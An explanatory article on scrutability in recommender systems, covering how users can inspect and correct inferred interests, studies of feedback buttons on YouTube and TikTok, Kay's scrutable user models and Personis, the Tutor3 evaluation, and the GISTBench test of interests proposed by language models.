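# Scrutability in Recommender Systems: How Users Check and Correct What a System Thinks They Like

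## Recommenders, interest models and explanations

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items, such as films, products, papers or news posts, for a particular person. It keeps an interest model, which is everything it stores and uses about that person's interests, whether or not anyone could read it. The system is scrutable if the person can inspect the interest model and correct it, and the corrections affect later recommendations. Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan (2019) noted in *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation* that most recommender systems are not scrutable.

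*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) gives an example of how a lack of scrutability can hurt users. A person whose friend is waiting for test results for a serious illness spends two weeks reading and watching whatever they can find about the disease. The results are reassuring and both of them put the matter behind them, but the disease may keep turning up in the person's feed. *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems* (Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes, 2019) gives a shopping example in which a customer buys a gift for somebody else and the shop's software counts it among the customer's own interests.

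The record of behaviour is accurate in both cases, since the reader did open those articles and the customer did buy that product. The error is in the inferred interest, which is the interest the system concluded from the behaviour rather than one the person declared. Such errors are hard to avoid because behaviour is ambiguous. Trattner points out that people finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they want to check whether it is true, and watch time alone cannot reliably separate these reasons.

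To correct this, the reader would first have to see that the illness is among their inferred interests and that it is why they keep getting those headlines. They would then need a way to remove that one interest without losing, say, their local newspaper's health coverage, and the removal would have to last. Trattner adds that "less of this", "none of this for a month" and "none of this until I say otherwise" are different requests, and that the person should also learn what will appear instead.

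### From behaviour to a ranked list

Recommender systems collect explicit signals, which are deliberate statements such as a star rating or a "like", and implicit signals, which are traces of ordinary use such as clicks, purchases and viewing time. From these, the system computes a score for each candidate item, sorts the items by score and shows the top of the list. It then uses what the person does with that list as new evidence for the next one. Jugovac and Jannach, in *Interacting with Recommenders*, describe the standard research formulation as finding a function that gives every item a personal relevance score for every user.

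The process can be fast. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts on the video service TikTok. An account first watched 25 cooking videos from the search page, then scrolled through 200 videos in its main feed, watching those about cooking and skipping the rest. Of those 200 videos, 89 were about cooking, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the figures were 89 and 3. Two weeks of anxious reading would give a feed this responsive a great deal of evidence.

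How the score comes about differs between families of methods, and so does what a person could read in the interest model.

Content-based methods describe both items and people with the same words, tags or attributes, such as genre and director. Suppose a model of a news reader's interests holds the weights "oncology" 0.9, "local news" 0.6 and "football" −0.3, and an article's score is the sum of the weights of its tags. An article on a new cancer ward in the reader's town, tagged "oncology" and "local news", scores 1.5. If the reader has no interest in oncology, they can spot the mistaken weight at a glance and set it to zero, which lowers the article's score to the 0.6 it gets for local news.

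Collaborative filtering, in its basic form, uses patterns across many users and ignores what the items are about. One variant finds people with similar histories and recommends what they liked. Another recommends items that tend to please the same people as the items this person already liked. Balog and colleagues consider the item-based variant easier to explain, because people recognise things they once liked but know nothing about the strangers who supposedly share their taste. Even so, this variant gives the person only a list of past items to read, with thirty articles about the illness but no entry for the illness itself.

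Embeddings are lists of learned numbers that stand for people and items. The best-known way to obtain them in this field, matrix factorisation, is itself a form of collaborative filtering. The system learns a list p for each person and a list q of the same length for each item, and adjusts the numbers until

score = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

comes close to the ratings or clicks on record. With p = (0.9, −0.2, 0.4) and q = (0.5, 0.1, 0.8), the score is 0.45 − 0.02 + 0.32 = 0.75. Real systems use many more numbers, and nobody assigns a meaning to any of them. Two weeks of reading about a disease may shift a good part of the list p, including numbers that also carry the reader's taste in politics or sport, so there is no single entry to reset. Deep neural networks, as Jannach and colleagues note, raise the same difficulty with their large sets of weights. (Programs can also compute embeddings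 from the text of an item. The items are then perfectly readable, but the numbers are not.)

Researchers have tried to name these dimensions, for instance by linking each to a product feature that customers mention in their reviews, which helps where such reviews exist. In general, though, the methods that are easiest to understand have not been the most accurate. Balog and colleagues report that collaborative filtering was significantly more accurate than content-based methods but less intuitive to explain. This partly explains why so many people could not read their interest model even if the company published it.

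### Why feedback on single items corrects a topic badly

According to Balog and colleagues, people who notice a wrong inference can usually either remove items from their history or change past ratings. Both act on one item at a time, while the wrong inference is about a whole topic.

A film service might estimate how much a person likes a genre by averaging their ratings of its films on a scale from −1 to 1. If it holds twenty old ratings of 0.8, changing one to −1 lowers the average only to 0.71, and deleting one leaves it at 0.8. The person would have to change nine of the twenty to −1 to push the estimate below zero, and each new rating would be untrue, since they liked those films when they saw them.

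Feedback on a single item is also ambiguous. A reader who rejects one article about the illness may be tired of the subject, the newspaper or alarming headlines. The interview study *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) distinguishes feedback on an object, such as one post or account, from feedback on a class, such as a topic. It treats the "Not interested" button as feedback on an object, and choosing topics from a menu or giving up on the platform as feedback on a class. One participant praised the button as the most direct way to express dislike, but others found that platforms responded to it slowly or hardly at all.

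Such buttons can reduce unwanted recommendations. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) had automated accounts watch 40 videos on a political or anti-religious topic in August 2022 and then apply one remedy 40 times. Pressing "Not interested" on recommended videos cut the topic's share of the YouTube homepage by 88% on average, and deleting videos from the watch history cut it by 77%. However, the deletions erased practically everything the account had watched on the topic, and these accounts had no years of other viewing to search through. Neither remedy significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video. In an accompanying survey, about 44% of American adult users did not know that the "Not interested" button existed.

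Results from real users are much weaker. The experiment in Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* gave volunteers a browser extension with a "Stop Recommending" button. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none in the control group, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group. The researchers then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. According to Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, removal from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

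The button that came first in one study came last in the other, most likely because it was used differently. The automated accounts pressed it up to 40 times against a single topic and did nothing else, whereas Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever annoyed them and carried on watching. This suggests that the reader in the example might clear the illness from the homepage by pressing the button many times on that topic alone, but that an occasional click will have little effect. In a reply to Mozilla printed by the technology site 9to5Google, YouTube said its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. By that account, YouTube did not intend the button to be used to correct a topic.

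Kaplan and colleagues tested whether users can correct their TikTok feeds and whether the corrections last. In a first test on cooking videos, marking each one "Not interested" reduced the topic to 4.75% of the feed, compared with 30.5% for accounts that kept watching. They then ran fifteen longer trials across cooking, fitness and sports betting. After 200 videos' worth of negative feedback, some accounts started watching the topic again while matched accounts continued to reject it. The topic came back significantly more strongly for the accounts that had resumed watching in 5 of the 15 trials where the feedback had been "Not interested", and in 11 of 15 where the accounts had only skipped the videos.

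This result can be read in the platform's favour, since the returning accounts watched every video on the topic that came up, and someone who has rediscovered cooking would want more cooking videos. But a recovering gambler who slips and watches gambling videos for an evening produces the same signals, and the button offers no way to distinguish the two cases in advance.

### What an explanation can be about

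People can only correct what they can see, and what they see depends on which part of the recommendation the system explains. Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues (2021), in *Input or Output*, distinguish three parts:

- **Input.** The explanation covers the interest model: what the system has concluded about the person's interests, and ideally from what evidence.
- **Process.** The explanation covers the algorithm, for example how it calculates the similarity between two users.
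- **Output.** The explanation covers one recommended item and gives a reason for it, such as "customers who are similar to you also like this", while the workings stay hidden.

Explanations of the output, the process and the input differ greatly in how well they help users correct a system. Amazon has long offered output explanations, which name the earlier purchase behind a recommendation and let the customer exclude it from future use. This works very well for the gift, where one purchase caused the whole mistake, but badly for the illness, because the reader would see the thirty articles one at a time, each as the reason for a different headline. An explanation of the process would tell the reader that recent reading counts heavily, but would give them nothing to change. Jannach and colleagues likewise expect explanations of a system's general strategy to be of limited use for control.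 Only an explanation of the input would show the illness as a single line that the reader could delete.

Guesmi and colleagues observe that explanations of the input are nonetheless the least studied of the three. They argue for explaining input and output together, as their research application RIMA does, so that people can connect the information the system holds about them with its recommendations.

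A system's designers may want an explanation to do quite different jobs. The standard list comes from the computer scientists Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff, who surveyed the field in *A Survey of Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2007). Tintarev (2023), in *Whom are you Explaining to, and Why?*, lists their seven goals with short definitions from the pair's later handbook chapter, which come to this:

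| Goal | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system arrives at its recommendations |
| Effectiveness | Lead people to choices that suit them |
| Persuasiveness | Win people over to an item |
| Trust | Make people more confident in the system |
| Scrutability | "Allow users to tell the system it is wrong" |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use |
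| Efficiency | Shorten the time a decision takes |

The seven goals of explanations can conflict, most obviously when a persuasive explanation leads someone to make a poor choice. Scrutability is the only goal that requires people to be able to respond to the system, since the other six can all be met by text that people only read. It has also received little attention. Jannach and colleagues report that in a review of more than 200 papers on explanations, only seven focused on scrutability.

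### The loop: infer, show, check, correct, recommend again

Scrutability in the full sense takes a cycle of five steps, some of which fall to the system and some to the person.

1. **Infer.** The system derives interests from behaviour, from declared preferences or from both.
2. **Show.** It presents an interest profile, the readable part of the interest model, and indicates how recommended items relate to it.
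3. **Check.** The person judges whether an item fits an interest they really have. This is the match check, and no system can perform it for them.
4. **Correct.** The person makes an edit: they add, remove or reword an interest.
5. **Recommend again.** The system ranks the items anew, and the edit changes the result in the direction the person intended.

*Interactive Explanations in Mobile Shopping Recommender Systems* (Lamche, Adıgüzel and Wörndl, 2014) describes a small mobile fashion app that lets shoppers correct its model of their tastes through its explanations. The model stores a weight for each value of each feature of a garment. For a shopper who has so far favoured red, the weights for red, blue and green might be (1, 0, 0). The app recommends a red dress with an explanation of the form "Mainly because you currently like red". If the shopper actually prefers blue and green, they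 can tap the explanation and select those colours. The weights then become (0, 0.5, 0.5), and the app uses them to choose its next recommendations.

The last step is easy here because the colour preferences shown on the screen are the same ones the system uses to rank items. A system that ranks by embeddings can display the same sentence and accept the same tap, but none of its numbers stands for "red". To act on the shopper's correction, that system needs a way to translate it into changes to a list of numbers that neither the shopper nor the developers can interpret.

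## Scrutability compared with transparency, justification, control and trust

Researchers use "scrutability" in different senses. The word came to recommender systems from user modelling, the study of how software represents its individual users. In that field, Judy Kay of the University of Sydney argued that people should be able to examine these representations. Later writers put more weight on correcting them, and one recent survey uses the word to mean something quite different.

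### From examining a model to correcting it

In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, Kay (2001) imagines Jane, who reads a personalised newspaper called Mynews. Jane might ask about two interests in her user model, Flipper films and the music of the composer Carr-Boyd. Kay holds that Jane should be able to find the value stored for each interest and a record of the processes that contributed to it. For the films, the record might show that she rated several of them highly, or that she ordered some from an online service that passed the information on.

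Kay writes that the interface should explain what it "believes about the user and why". She thinks the strongest reason is to give users a feeling of control, because people who know that software has adapted a page to them will wonder what others would see and whether they are missing something. She also cites the 1995 European data protection directive, which called for personal data to be provided in an "intelligible form", with any available information about its source.

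Kay treated correction as something people do with a scrutable model, whereas later writers made it part of the definition. *Learner Control* (2001), Kay's paper on software that teaches, defines a scrutable learner model as one that lets the learner see both the model and the processes behind its conclusions. It adds that learners can assess whether the model is correct, and that tools should help them change it and undo the change. A student could even make the model describe someone far more knowledgeable and see how the teaching changes.

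Some researchers kept the narrower sense. Cheverst, Byun and colleagues (2005), in *Exploring Issues of User Model Transparency and Proactive Behaviour*, define scrutability as a person's ability to interrogate their user model to understand what the system does, and they plot it on a separate axis from control. Their own system learned when an office worker liked the fan on and stored this as IF-THEN rules. They rate it high on both axes because the worker could read and override the rules. They contrast it with the Adaptive House in Colorado, which learned to run the lights but let its inhabitants neither scrutinise its behaviour nor explicitly influence it. They also quote Kay and her co-authors, who called scrutability "a foundation for user control", which again implies that the two are distinct.

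Tintarev and Masthoff define scrutability as letting users tell the system it is wrong. This mentions only correction, though it implies examination, since people need to see a mistake before they can report it. Taken literally, the definition is also rather weak, because a system could meet it by accepting complaints and ignoring them. Balog and colleagues are stricter and require a "direct and meaningful way" for users to revise their model. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, require a description of the person that is short and clear enough to review and edit directly. They propose measuring how well an edit achieves what the person wanted, for example whether certain unwanted items disappear.

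### Reading, judging and correcting

Together, these definitions require that the person can read the interest model, judge whether it matches their interests, and make a correction that takes effect.

People can have access to their model and still not understand it. Kay gives the example of a student who opens their learner model for mathematics and finds an entry called "minuend" (the number from which another is subtracted). A student who does not know the word cannot understand that part of the model, let alone control it. Kay therefore wants explanations of the terms, along with an overview for large models and tools for looking at the details. Length can also make a model hard to read. Radlinski and colleagues warn that keyword profiles with many entries at different levels of detail lead to complicated interfaces and a lot of work. When people cannot read the model, they see only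 its effects, such as another week of headlines about an illness, and have to guess the cause.

A profile entry can be readable and still be hard to judge. Suppose the news reader's profile says "health: 0.8". This could refer to the friend's illness, the local hospital or advice on running, and the reader might agree with two of the three. The "why" in Kay's definition would resolve this if a record showed that the entry rests on thirty articles from a single fortnight. Accurate predictions cannot replace the reader's judgement, since an anxious person may click on a frightening headline, as the system predicted, and still not want an interest in the disease on their profile. Kay offers the user's judgement as a partial answer to the objection that adaptive systems infer too much from too little.

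Correction fails if people do not know it is possible. *How to give the user a sense of control* reports an evaluation of Tutor3, a web-based tutor that added or removed passages of a Unix course according to each student's answers to a few profile questions. A separate page marked added passages in green and removed ones in red. Five participants worked through the course as a fictitious student, and all understood that the profile answers determined what they saw. Yet after filling in the profile, one believed they could not influence the adaptation, another thought they might be able to but did not know how, and a third did not realise at first that they could change the answers later. The screen had displayed a notice that they could change their profile at any time. One participant never found how to return to the profile, and three needed help to find the explanation.

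Five people are too few to show how common such misunderstandings are. But the evaluators concluded that scrutability is "quite difficult to support" even in Tutor3, which was about as simple as such a system can be. Its model contained only the students' own answers, whereas a recommender system that infers interests from years of clicks has much more to explain to its users.

A correction that does not change the recommendations wastes the person's effort and may leave them worse off, because they now think they have dealt with the problem.

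### Cases where the concepts come apart

A system can have some of these properties without the others. In each of the following cases, a news service has wrongly inferred that a user is interested in an illness.

| Case | Transparency | Control | Scrutability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service shows the exact weights it uses but offers no way to change them | Yes | No | No |
| The service offers a button that mutes a topic but hides its interest model | No | Yes | No |
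| The service gives an appealing reason that played no part in the ranking | No | No | No |
| The service shows a profile full of mistakes and lets the reader delete them, with effect | For the profile | Yes | Yes |

A reader who can see the exact weights knows that the headlines keep coming because "oncology" has a weight of 0.9. The explanation is accurate, and the reader can check whether the weight matches their interests, but they can only change it by behaving differently and hoping that it falls. *Enhancing Explainability and Scrutability of Recommender Systems* (Ghazimatin, 2023) describes a similar case, in which a film service explains its action recommendations by pointing to action films the viewer has already watched. This explanation doesn't show a viewer who wants fewer action films how to reduce them.

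Balog and colleagues write that transparency and scrutability are "closely tied together, yet one does not imply the other". A system that shows users its weights but gives them no way to edit them is transparent without being scrutable. Scrutability always requires an accurate view of the interests the system has recorded for the user, but it doesn't require transparency about the rest of the system. A news reader could delete an illness from their profile and see the related headlines disappear without ever learning how the service weighs freshness, popularity or its contracts with publishers.

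A mute button lets readers control their recommendations without showing them what the service has inferred about them. It works well as long as the reader guesses correctly what to mute. If the service has inferred that the reader is worried about health in general, muting one disease will leave articles about supplements and screening tests in place, and the reader cannot find out why.

In *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders*, Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues (2012) tested the effects of inspection and control separately in an experiment with 267 Facebook users and a music recommender. Before the recommendations appeared, participants adjusted the weights of bands they liked, the weights of their friends, or nothing. They then saw either a plain list of recommended artists or a graph linking these artists to their friends and to their own liked bands. The graph and the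 adjustable weights each independently improved participants' sense that they understood the system. Control can therefore help people feel they understand a recommender even when they see little of its workings, although they may still be unable to find a mistake in it.

At its worst, a justification gives an appealing but irrelevant reason. For example, a news service might label an article about an illness "Because you follow local news" when it recommended the article because of the reader's recent medical reading. A reader who believes the label might remove local news from their interests, and would then lose local coverage while still getting articles about the illness.

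Ghazimatin makes the same point about FAIRY, her own method for explaining a social media feed. FAIRY finds paths from a person's past actions to an item in the feed, using only information that the person can see and not the recommender itself. She warns that such explanations may mislead people who use them to change what they are recommended. Her alternative, PRINCE, finds the smallest set of past actions whose removal would displace the top recommendation. In her example, a person who had not liked the books *Becoming* and *Dreams from My Father* would have received a book on nutrition instead of one on addiction. The recommendation does depend on these actions, so a person who undoes them will get the replacement that PRINCE predicts.

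Justifications are not always deceptive. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, point out that "It is a funny comedy" can help someone choose a film even if the system picked it by collaborative filtering. The sentence is true of the film and doesn't describe the algorithm. According to Balog and colleagues, providers often choose justifications because the algorithm is too complex to describe or because they want to protect their technology. This is reasonable if the aim is to help someone decide what to watch. It becomes a problem when the service presents the justification as the actual cause of the recommendation, especially if it also invites people to edit that justification.

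### Why trust is a different kind of thing

Transparency, justification, control and scrutability are properties of a system or of its explanations. An investigator can establish them by comparing an explanation with the code, or by making an edit and checking the next recommendations. Readability depends partly on the reader, as the "minuend" example shows, but it can still be tested. Trust is a state of the user. Two people can trust the same service to very different degrees, and either can trust it too much or too little.

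Suppose the reader opens the profile full of mistakes and finds the illness, baby products and a football club they dislike. Their confidence in the service will probably fall, and it should, because the service was making these mistakes before they looked. But they are now much better able to correct it. Tintarev and Masthoff likewise expect transparency to raise or lower trust depending on how confident people are in the workings they are shown. A company that judges its explanations only by how much they increase trust would have a reason to hide such a profile. Experiments with users are needed to find out how often trust actually falls.

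Whether people can have good reason to trust a recommender without scrutability depends on what they trust it to do. Outside auditors can establish that a service is accurate on average, or that it does not sell medical data, and people can rely on those findings without opening their profiles. But only the user can check whether a profile matches their real interests, so trusting the profile may require scrutability, or at least some other way for the user to compare the inferred interests with their own. Scrutability also has an indirect benefit, according to Kay, because programmers become more accountable when they know that users will have access to the model.

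### A rival definition for model designers

Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022) define scrutability differently in *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems*, a survey that draws on more than 100 papers. They use the term for whether explanations "exactly correspond to the recommendation results", that is, whether and how the list of recommendations would change if the explanation were different. They distinguish this from transparency, which concerns the inside of the model; the correspondence can be tested from outside. They also say that transparency and scrutability mainly serve model designers, while effectiveness serves users and persuasiveness serves providers such as sellers.

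The survey describes two measures, taken from work on counterfactual explanations, that suit this definition. The probability of necessity is the share of recommended items that would drop out of the list if the system ignored the features named in the explanation. The probability of sufficiency is the share that would stay in the list if the system used only those features. For example, suppose articles need a total score of 1.0 to make the list, and one article scores 0.9 for "oncology" and 0.6 for "local news". An explanation that names only oncology passes the test of necessity, because the article scores 0.6 without that feature and drops out. It fails the test of sufficiency, because the 0.9 for oncology is not enough to keep the article in the list. An explanation that named both features would pass both tests.

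The service would also pass the tests if the reader had no interest in oncology. This definition does not require the inferred interest to be true, or anyone outside the company to be able to change it. An engineer could run the whole test on stored data without involving any users. Under the user-centred definition, a service that scored perfectly but did not let users make edits would not be scrutable at all.

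The test is still useful to people who hold the user-centred view. If the list stays the same when the system ignores the features in an explanation, editing those features probably won't change it, unless the designers have built another way for the edit to take effect. Correspondence between explanation and output is therefore nearly a precondition for effective correction, but it doesn't show whether users can check the system's view of their tastes or correct it.

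How scrutability is defined also affects what counts as evidence for it. Chen and colleagues list the 2019 paper by Balog and colleagues among their representative works on scrutability, although that paper defines the term by the user's ability to correct the system. *Connectionist Recommendation in the Wild* (Pardos, Fan and Jiang, 2018), which describes a course recommender for students at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the term for extracting readable information from a neural network, but not correcting it. A claim that a new recommender is "scrutable" may therefore mean that its users can correct it, that its explanations track its output or that its developers can partly interpret it.

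### Must the profile be the whole basis of recommendation?

Even those who want users to be able to correct their profiles disagree about how much of the system the profile must govern. Radlinski and colleagues take the strict position, proposing that a recommender rely solely on a short description of the person in ordinary language, with no hidden list of numbers.

The main argument for this is that hidden evidence can outvote an edit. Suppose a service computes

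score = 0.3 × match with the profile + 0.7 × hidden score

An article about the illness matches the profile fully (1.0) and has a hidden score of 0.9, which gives it a combined score of 0.93. When the reader deletes the illness from the profile, the match falls to 0, but the article still scores 0.63. An article on gardening, which the reader loves, has a match of 1.0 but a hidden score of only 0.4, which gives 0.58. The illness article still ranks higher, even though the reader judged the profile correctly and made the right edit. This could not happen if the ranking depended only on the profile. In that case, explanations that quoted the profile could also credibly be said to describe the cause of a recommendation, and the reader could find every interest that influenced the ranking in the profile.

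One argument for accepting a readable layer among hidden ones is that a profile short enough to check is too short to hold everything useful. Radlinski and colleagues acknowledge that a longer description captures more about a person but takes more effort to scrutinise. Even a long description could not list every film someone has watched or every song they have heard, so they allow that a system may need some side information, for instance to avoid recommending the same thing twice. They also note that what people say they prefer may differ from what they choose. A profile that contained only stated preferences would miss tastes that people act on but would not put into words. Radlinski and colleagues point out that the earlier system of Balog and colleagues ranked items using numerical weights that did not appear in the text shown to users, so it did not meet the strict standard either.

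The second position is more practical, and it is compatible with scrutability if a user's edit reliably overrides the hidden evidence. In the example above, the service could exclude the topic the reader deleted and rank everything else by the hidden score. It would then respect the reader's edit while still using most of the information in its numbers.

The reader would have no assurance about interests that the profile omits. The hidden score might still favour articles about debt or divorce because of something in the reader's history, and the profile would have no line to delete. Such a service is scrutable only for the interests it lists. The kind of hidden information therefore matters as much as the amount. A record of articles already read cannot bring back articles about the illness if it is used only to filter out repeats, but a learned list of numbers that helps to rank every article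 can.

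## The evidence behind an inferred interest

Suppose a music service lists "jazz" among a listener's interests. This label is hard to judge on its own, because the listener may love two jazz singers and care for nothing else in the genre, or may just play piano trios in the background while working. The recordings that led to the label are the best guide to what it means.

The evidence also helps the listener choose the right correction. If a flatmate played the recordings on the listener's account, deleting "jazz" will help only until the flatmate plays more. If the service files film soundtracks under jazz, deleting the entry may stop it from recommending soundtracks the listener likes.

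Even a correct inference can unsettle users who cannot see the evidence for it. In *MyPlace*, Carmichael, Kay and Kummerfeld imagine a new postgraduate student, Jenny, who walks into a building full of hidden location sensors. The sensors detect her phone, and the notice boards switch to notices for new postgraduates as she approaches. The notices suit her, but she is disturbed because she has no idea how the system knows she is there.

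### Storing evidence first and interpreting it later

The simplest model of an interest is a single number that rises or falls with each click. It takes up little space, but nobody can later work out how it reached its current value. Kay's accretion representation keeps the individual observations and postpones interpreting them. According to Kay, this lets an interface explain the user model by pointing to the sources of information and how the system interprets them. Kay had pursued the same aim in *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* (1994), which describes several programs, including a film adviser, and viewing tools that help users make sure their models are correct.

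Personis' *Introduction* sets out the procedure for Personis, a server that stores user models and answers other programs' questions about them:

1. An application, such as a music player, "tells" the model about an observation.
2. Personis adds the time, the registered name of the application and the type of evidence, for instance "explicit" for something the person stated.
3. It appends the observation to a list that belongs to one component of the model, such as a liking for jazz. Earlier entries stay as they were.
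4. When an application "asks" about that component, a filter selects the evidence that this application may see.
5. A resolver, which is a function that turns evidence into a value, computes the answer.

The model stores only evidence about jazz until an application requests a conclusion. Carmichael and colleagues use the same method for locations. When a sensor detects Bob's phone, the system stores the event with its time. It considers which devices Bob carries and which sensors have detected them only when someone wants to know where he is. Carmichael and colleagues value this because the system doesn't have to interpret data as it arrives. For a person checking their profile, the greater benefit is that the system keeps the evidence, so they can also ask how their music preferences have changed.

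An example shows what the resolver contributes. On 1 March a listener says on a sign-up form that they dislike jazz, and the model stores this as −1. Between 4 and 13 March they click on five jazz recordings, and the model stores each click as +1. Two applications then query whether the listener likes jazz.

- The first application's resolver uses the latest explicit statement and considers behaviour only if there is none. It returns −1, and the application recommends no jazz.
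- The second application's resolver averages all the evidence. It returns (−1 + 5) / 6 ≈ 0.67, and the application recommends jazz.

Both resolvers worked as their designers intended, and the Personis documentation encourages such disagreement ("Embrace inconsistency, multiple interpretations!"). But a listener who sees only the six observations cannot tell which answer an application will get or predict the effect of a correction, so they need to see the resolver too. For example, if they remove two clicks that a flatmate made, the average falls only to 0.5 and the application keeps recommending jazz.

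The order of events can also matter. Personis' *Application Program Interface* explains that the default resolver uses the most recent piece of evidence. In the example, that is the click of 13 March, so the answer is +1. If the listener had declared their dislike on 14 March, the default resolver would have returned −1, but a single click on 15 March would have changed it back to +1. A correction can last only if the resolver gives a person's statements more weight than their later clicks.

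With accretion, years of listening produce thousands of observations, which nobody will read without a summary. The evidence can also be more sensitive than the label. A dated list of thirty articles about an illness reveals more than the word "oncology", and a reader who corrects that interest may also want the list deleted, but accretion depends on keeping it.

The method also requires each interest to have a separate component with its own list. This suits systems that store named interests, and Guesmi and colleagues' RIMA likewise shows the source of each interest. A recommender that ranks by embeddings has no such component to attach a list to.

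### What students could see in Tutor

Personis connects a conclusion to its evidence. Users may also want to see how something in their model affects what appears on the screen, and Marek Czarkowski and Kay built a series of teaching systems to show this. *Bringing Scrutability to Adaptive Hypertext Teaching* (Czarkowski and Kay, 2000) describes the first, ADAPT-Tutor, which they used in a large first-year university course. Teachers wrote the material in an authoring tool called ADAPT, and students read it in Tutor. Students could see which parts of their user model had affected a document and could change the model at any time (Czarkowski and Kay, 2002, *A Scrutable Adaptive Hypertext*).

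In a field trial, 113 students registered with Tutor. Czarkowski and Kay's *How to give the user a sense of control* (2003) reports that 29% of them explored how it adapted the material, and that 27% of those, about nine students, checked what it had included or left out. Czarkowski and Kay thought the trial went quite well, but it also exposed a gap in the design, because Tutor showed where it had left something out but not the missing text. After an evaluation of the second version found that users could not scrutinise it effectively, Czarkowski and Kay completely redesigned the explanations for Tutor3.

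Tutor3 placed a "How was this page adapted to you?" link at the bottom of each adapted page. Clicking it showed the profile questions that had affected the page, with the student's current answers. A "show me" link beside each question opened the page of green and red passages in a second window. An icon in each passage gave the exact rule, such as including the passage if the student's objective was to revise. Students could therefore trace any change to a single answer and return to the profile to alter that answer.

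The evaluation used the think-aloud method, in which people voice their thoughts while they work. The five participants were a secondary school student, two third-year computer science students and two adults with basic computer skills. All five played Fred, a fictitious student who wanted to learn the material rather than revise it and had no interest in historical background, so the evaluators knew exactly what Tutor3 should show on every page. A worksheet covered each issue in three tasks to check whether the participants' answers were consistent. Near the end, participants had to predict how one sentence would read if Fred wanted to revise, before they changed his answer.

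Three of the five participants could interpret the explanations and use them to change the page as they wished. The hardest part was finding the explanations. Three participants needed help, and one saw the explanation without clicking because of a browser fault, so only one found the link unaided.

One participant who had missed the link instead changed an answer in the profile, went back to the lesson and looked for differences. This method revealed the added text but not the removed text, and it did not help predict the sentence. Users of a recommender system that hides its evidence have to experiment in much the same way, but their task is harder because a feed changes between visits even if they do nothing, and they never see what the system left out.

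Czarkowski and Kay suggested a short tutorial but conceded that it would only help students who took it. They also thought it unwise to move on to more complex user models before people could scrutinise one as simple as Tutor3's, with its eight profile questions.

### Checking interests proposed by language models

A language model can now read a log of someone's activity and propose interests in ordinary words. These are easy to read, but a plausible interest may have little or no support in the log. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) presents a test from Meta that checks each proposed interest against the user's history.

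The model receives a list of items with descriptions and a note of what the user did with each one. It must propose specific interests and cite the items that support them. A second language model discards any cited item that has nothing to do with the interest. The interest then passes if the remaining items include at least

- two explicit positive signals, such as likes, saves, shares or clicks,
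- three implicit ones, chiefly long viewing, or
- one explicit signal and two implicit ones.

The test requires more implicit signals than explicit ones because people may leave a video running when they are distracted. It also tolerates some contradictory evidence, up to three skips or two dislikes, since people skip videos because of mood or timing. The instructions to the model include these thresholds, so it cannot fail merely because the standard was withheld.

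To calculate scores, the researchers sort the interests into 325 categories. "LeBron James" and "NBA Draft Picks" both fall under basketball, so a model gains nothing by proposing the same interest in several forms. Precision is the share of the model's proposals that passed the test. Recall is the share it found of all the categories in which at least one tested model had an interest that passed. Suppose a model proposes interests in four categories for a listener and those in three of them pass, while all the models together found six. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 50%. The main score is the harmonic mean of the two, here 60%.

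A model could do well on these measures by proposing "entertainment" for everybody. A separate specificity score guards against this. A judge model receives the interest and 50 items, at most five of which the first model cited, and must pick out the cited ones. An interest as broad as "entertainment" would barely help it do so.

Fostiropoulos and colleagues tested eleven models on data about short videos, music and books. For their own dataset they built synthetic users by pooling 30 days of activity from groups of at least ten real people with similar interests. These are some of the results on that dataset:

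| Model | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.1% | 60.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 | 67.8% | 53.5% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 43.9% | 56.5% |
| Claude 4.6 | 50.0% | 49.1% | 50.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 12.9% | 15.9% |

(Each figure is a median across users, so the combined score need not follow exactly from the other two.)

Every model had higher precision than recall on this dataset, and Fostiropoulos and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is missed interests rather than invented ones. Still, with a precision of 67.8%, about a third of GPT-5's proposals for a typical user lacked the required support. Missed interests are also the harder problem for a person checking a profile, who can delete a wrong entry but may not notice a missing one. Which interests are missed depends heavily on the model. In a comparison of seven models, 41.4% of the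 categories were found by only one model, and just 1.3% by all seven.

Most rejected interests had too few positive signals, while contradictory signals contributed to between 1% and 23% of rejections, depending on the model. Fostiropoulos and colleagues blame the models' difficulty counting and attributing evidence. However, a rejected interest may still be well founded, because the test counts only the evidence the model cites. For example, the test would reject "jazz" if someone had liked ten jazz videos but the model cited only one of them.

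With 200 interactions from a user's history at a time instead of 50, GPT-OSS-120B proposed 49 interests instead of 109, and its recall rose. Even 49 interests, each with its own evidence, are a lot for one person to check.

These citations also differ from the lists in Personis, where the resolver computes the answer from the stored evidence. GISTBench can show that the cited items support an interest, but not that the model inferred the interest from them. A listener could delete every cited recording and find that the model still proposes jazz because of other recordings.

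### Whether the person engaged and whether they want it

Under GISTBench's thresholds, two relevant clicks are enough to count a topic as an interest. The friend's illness would therefore easily pass as an interest of the news reader, who clicked on thirty articles about it. Jazz would also pass for the listener in the earlier example, since the test tolerates one dislike alongside five clicks. Both results correctly show that the person engaged with the topic, but not whether they want it in their recommendations.

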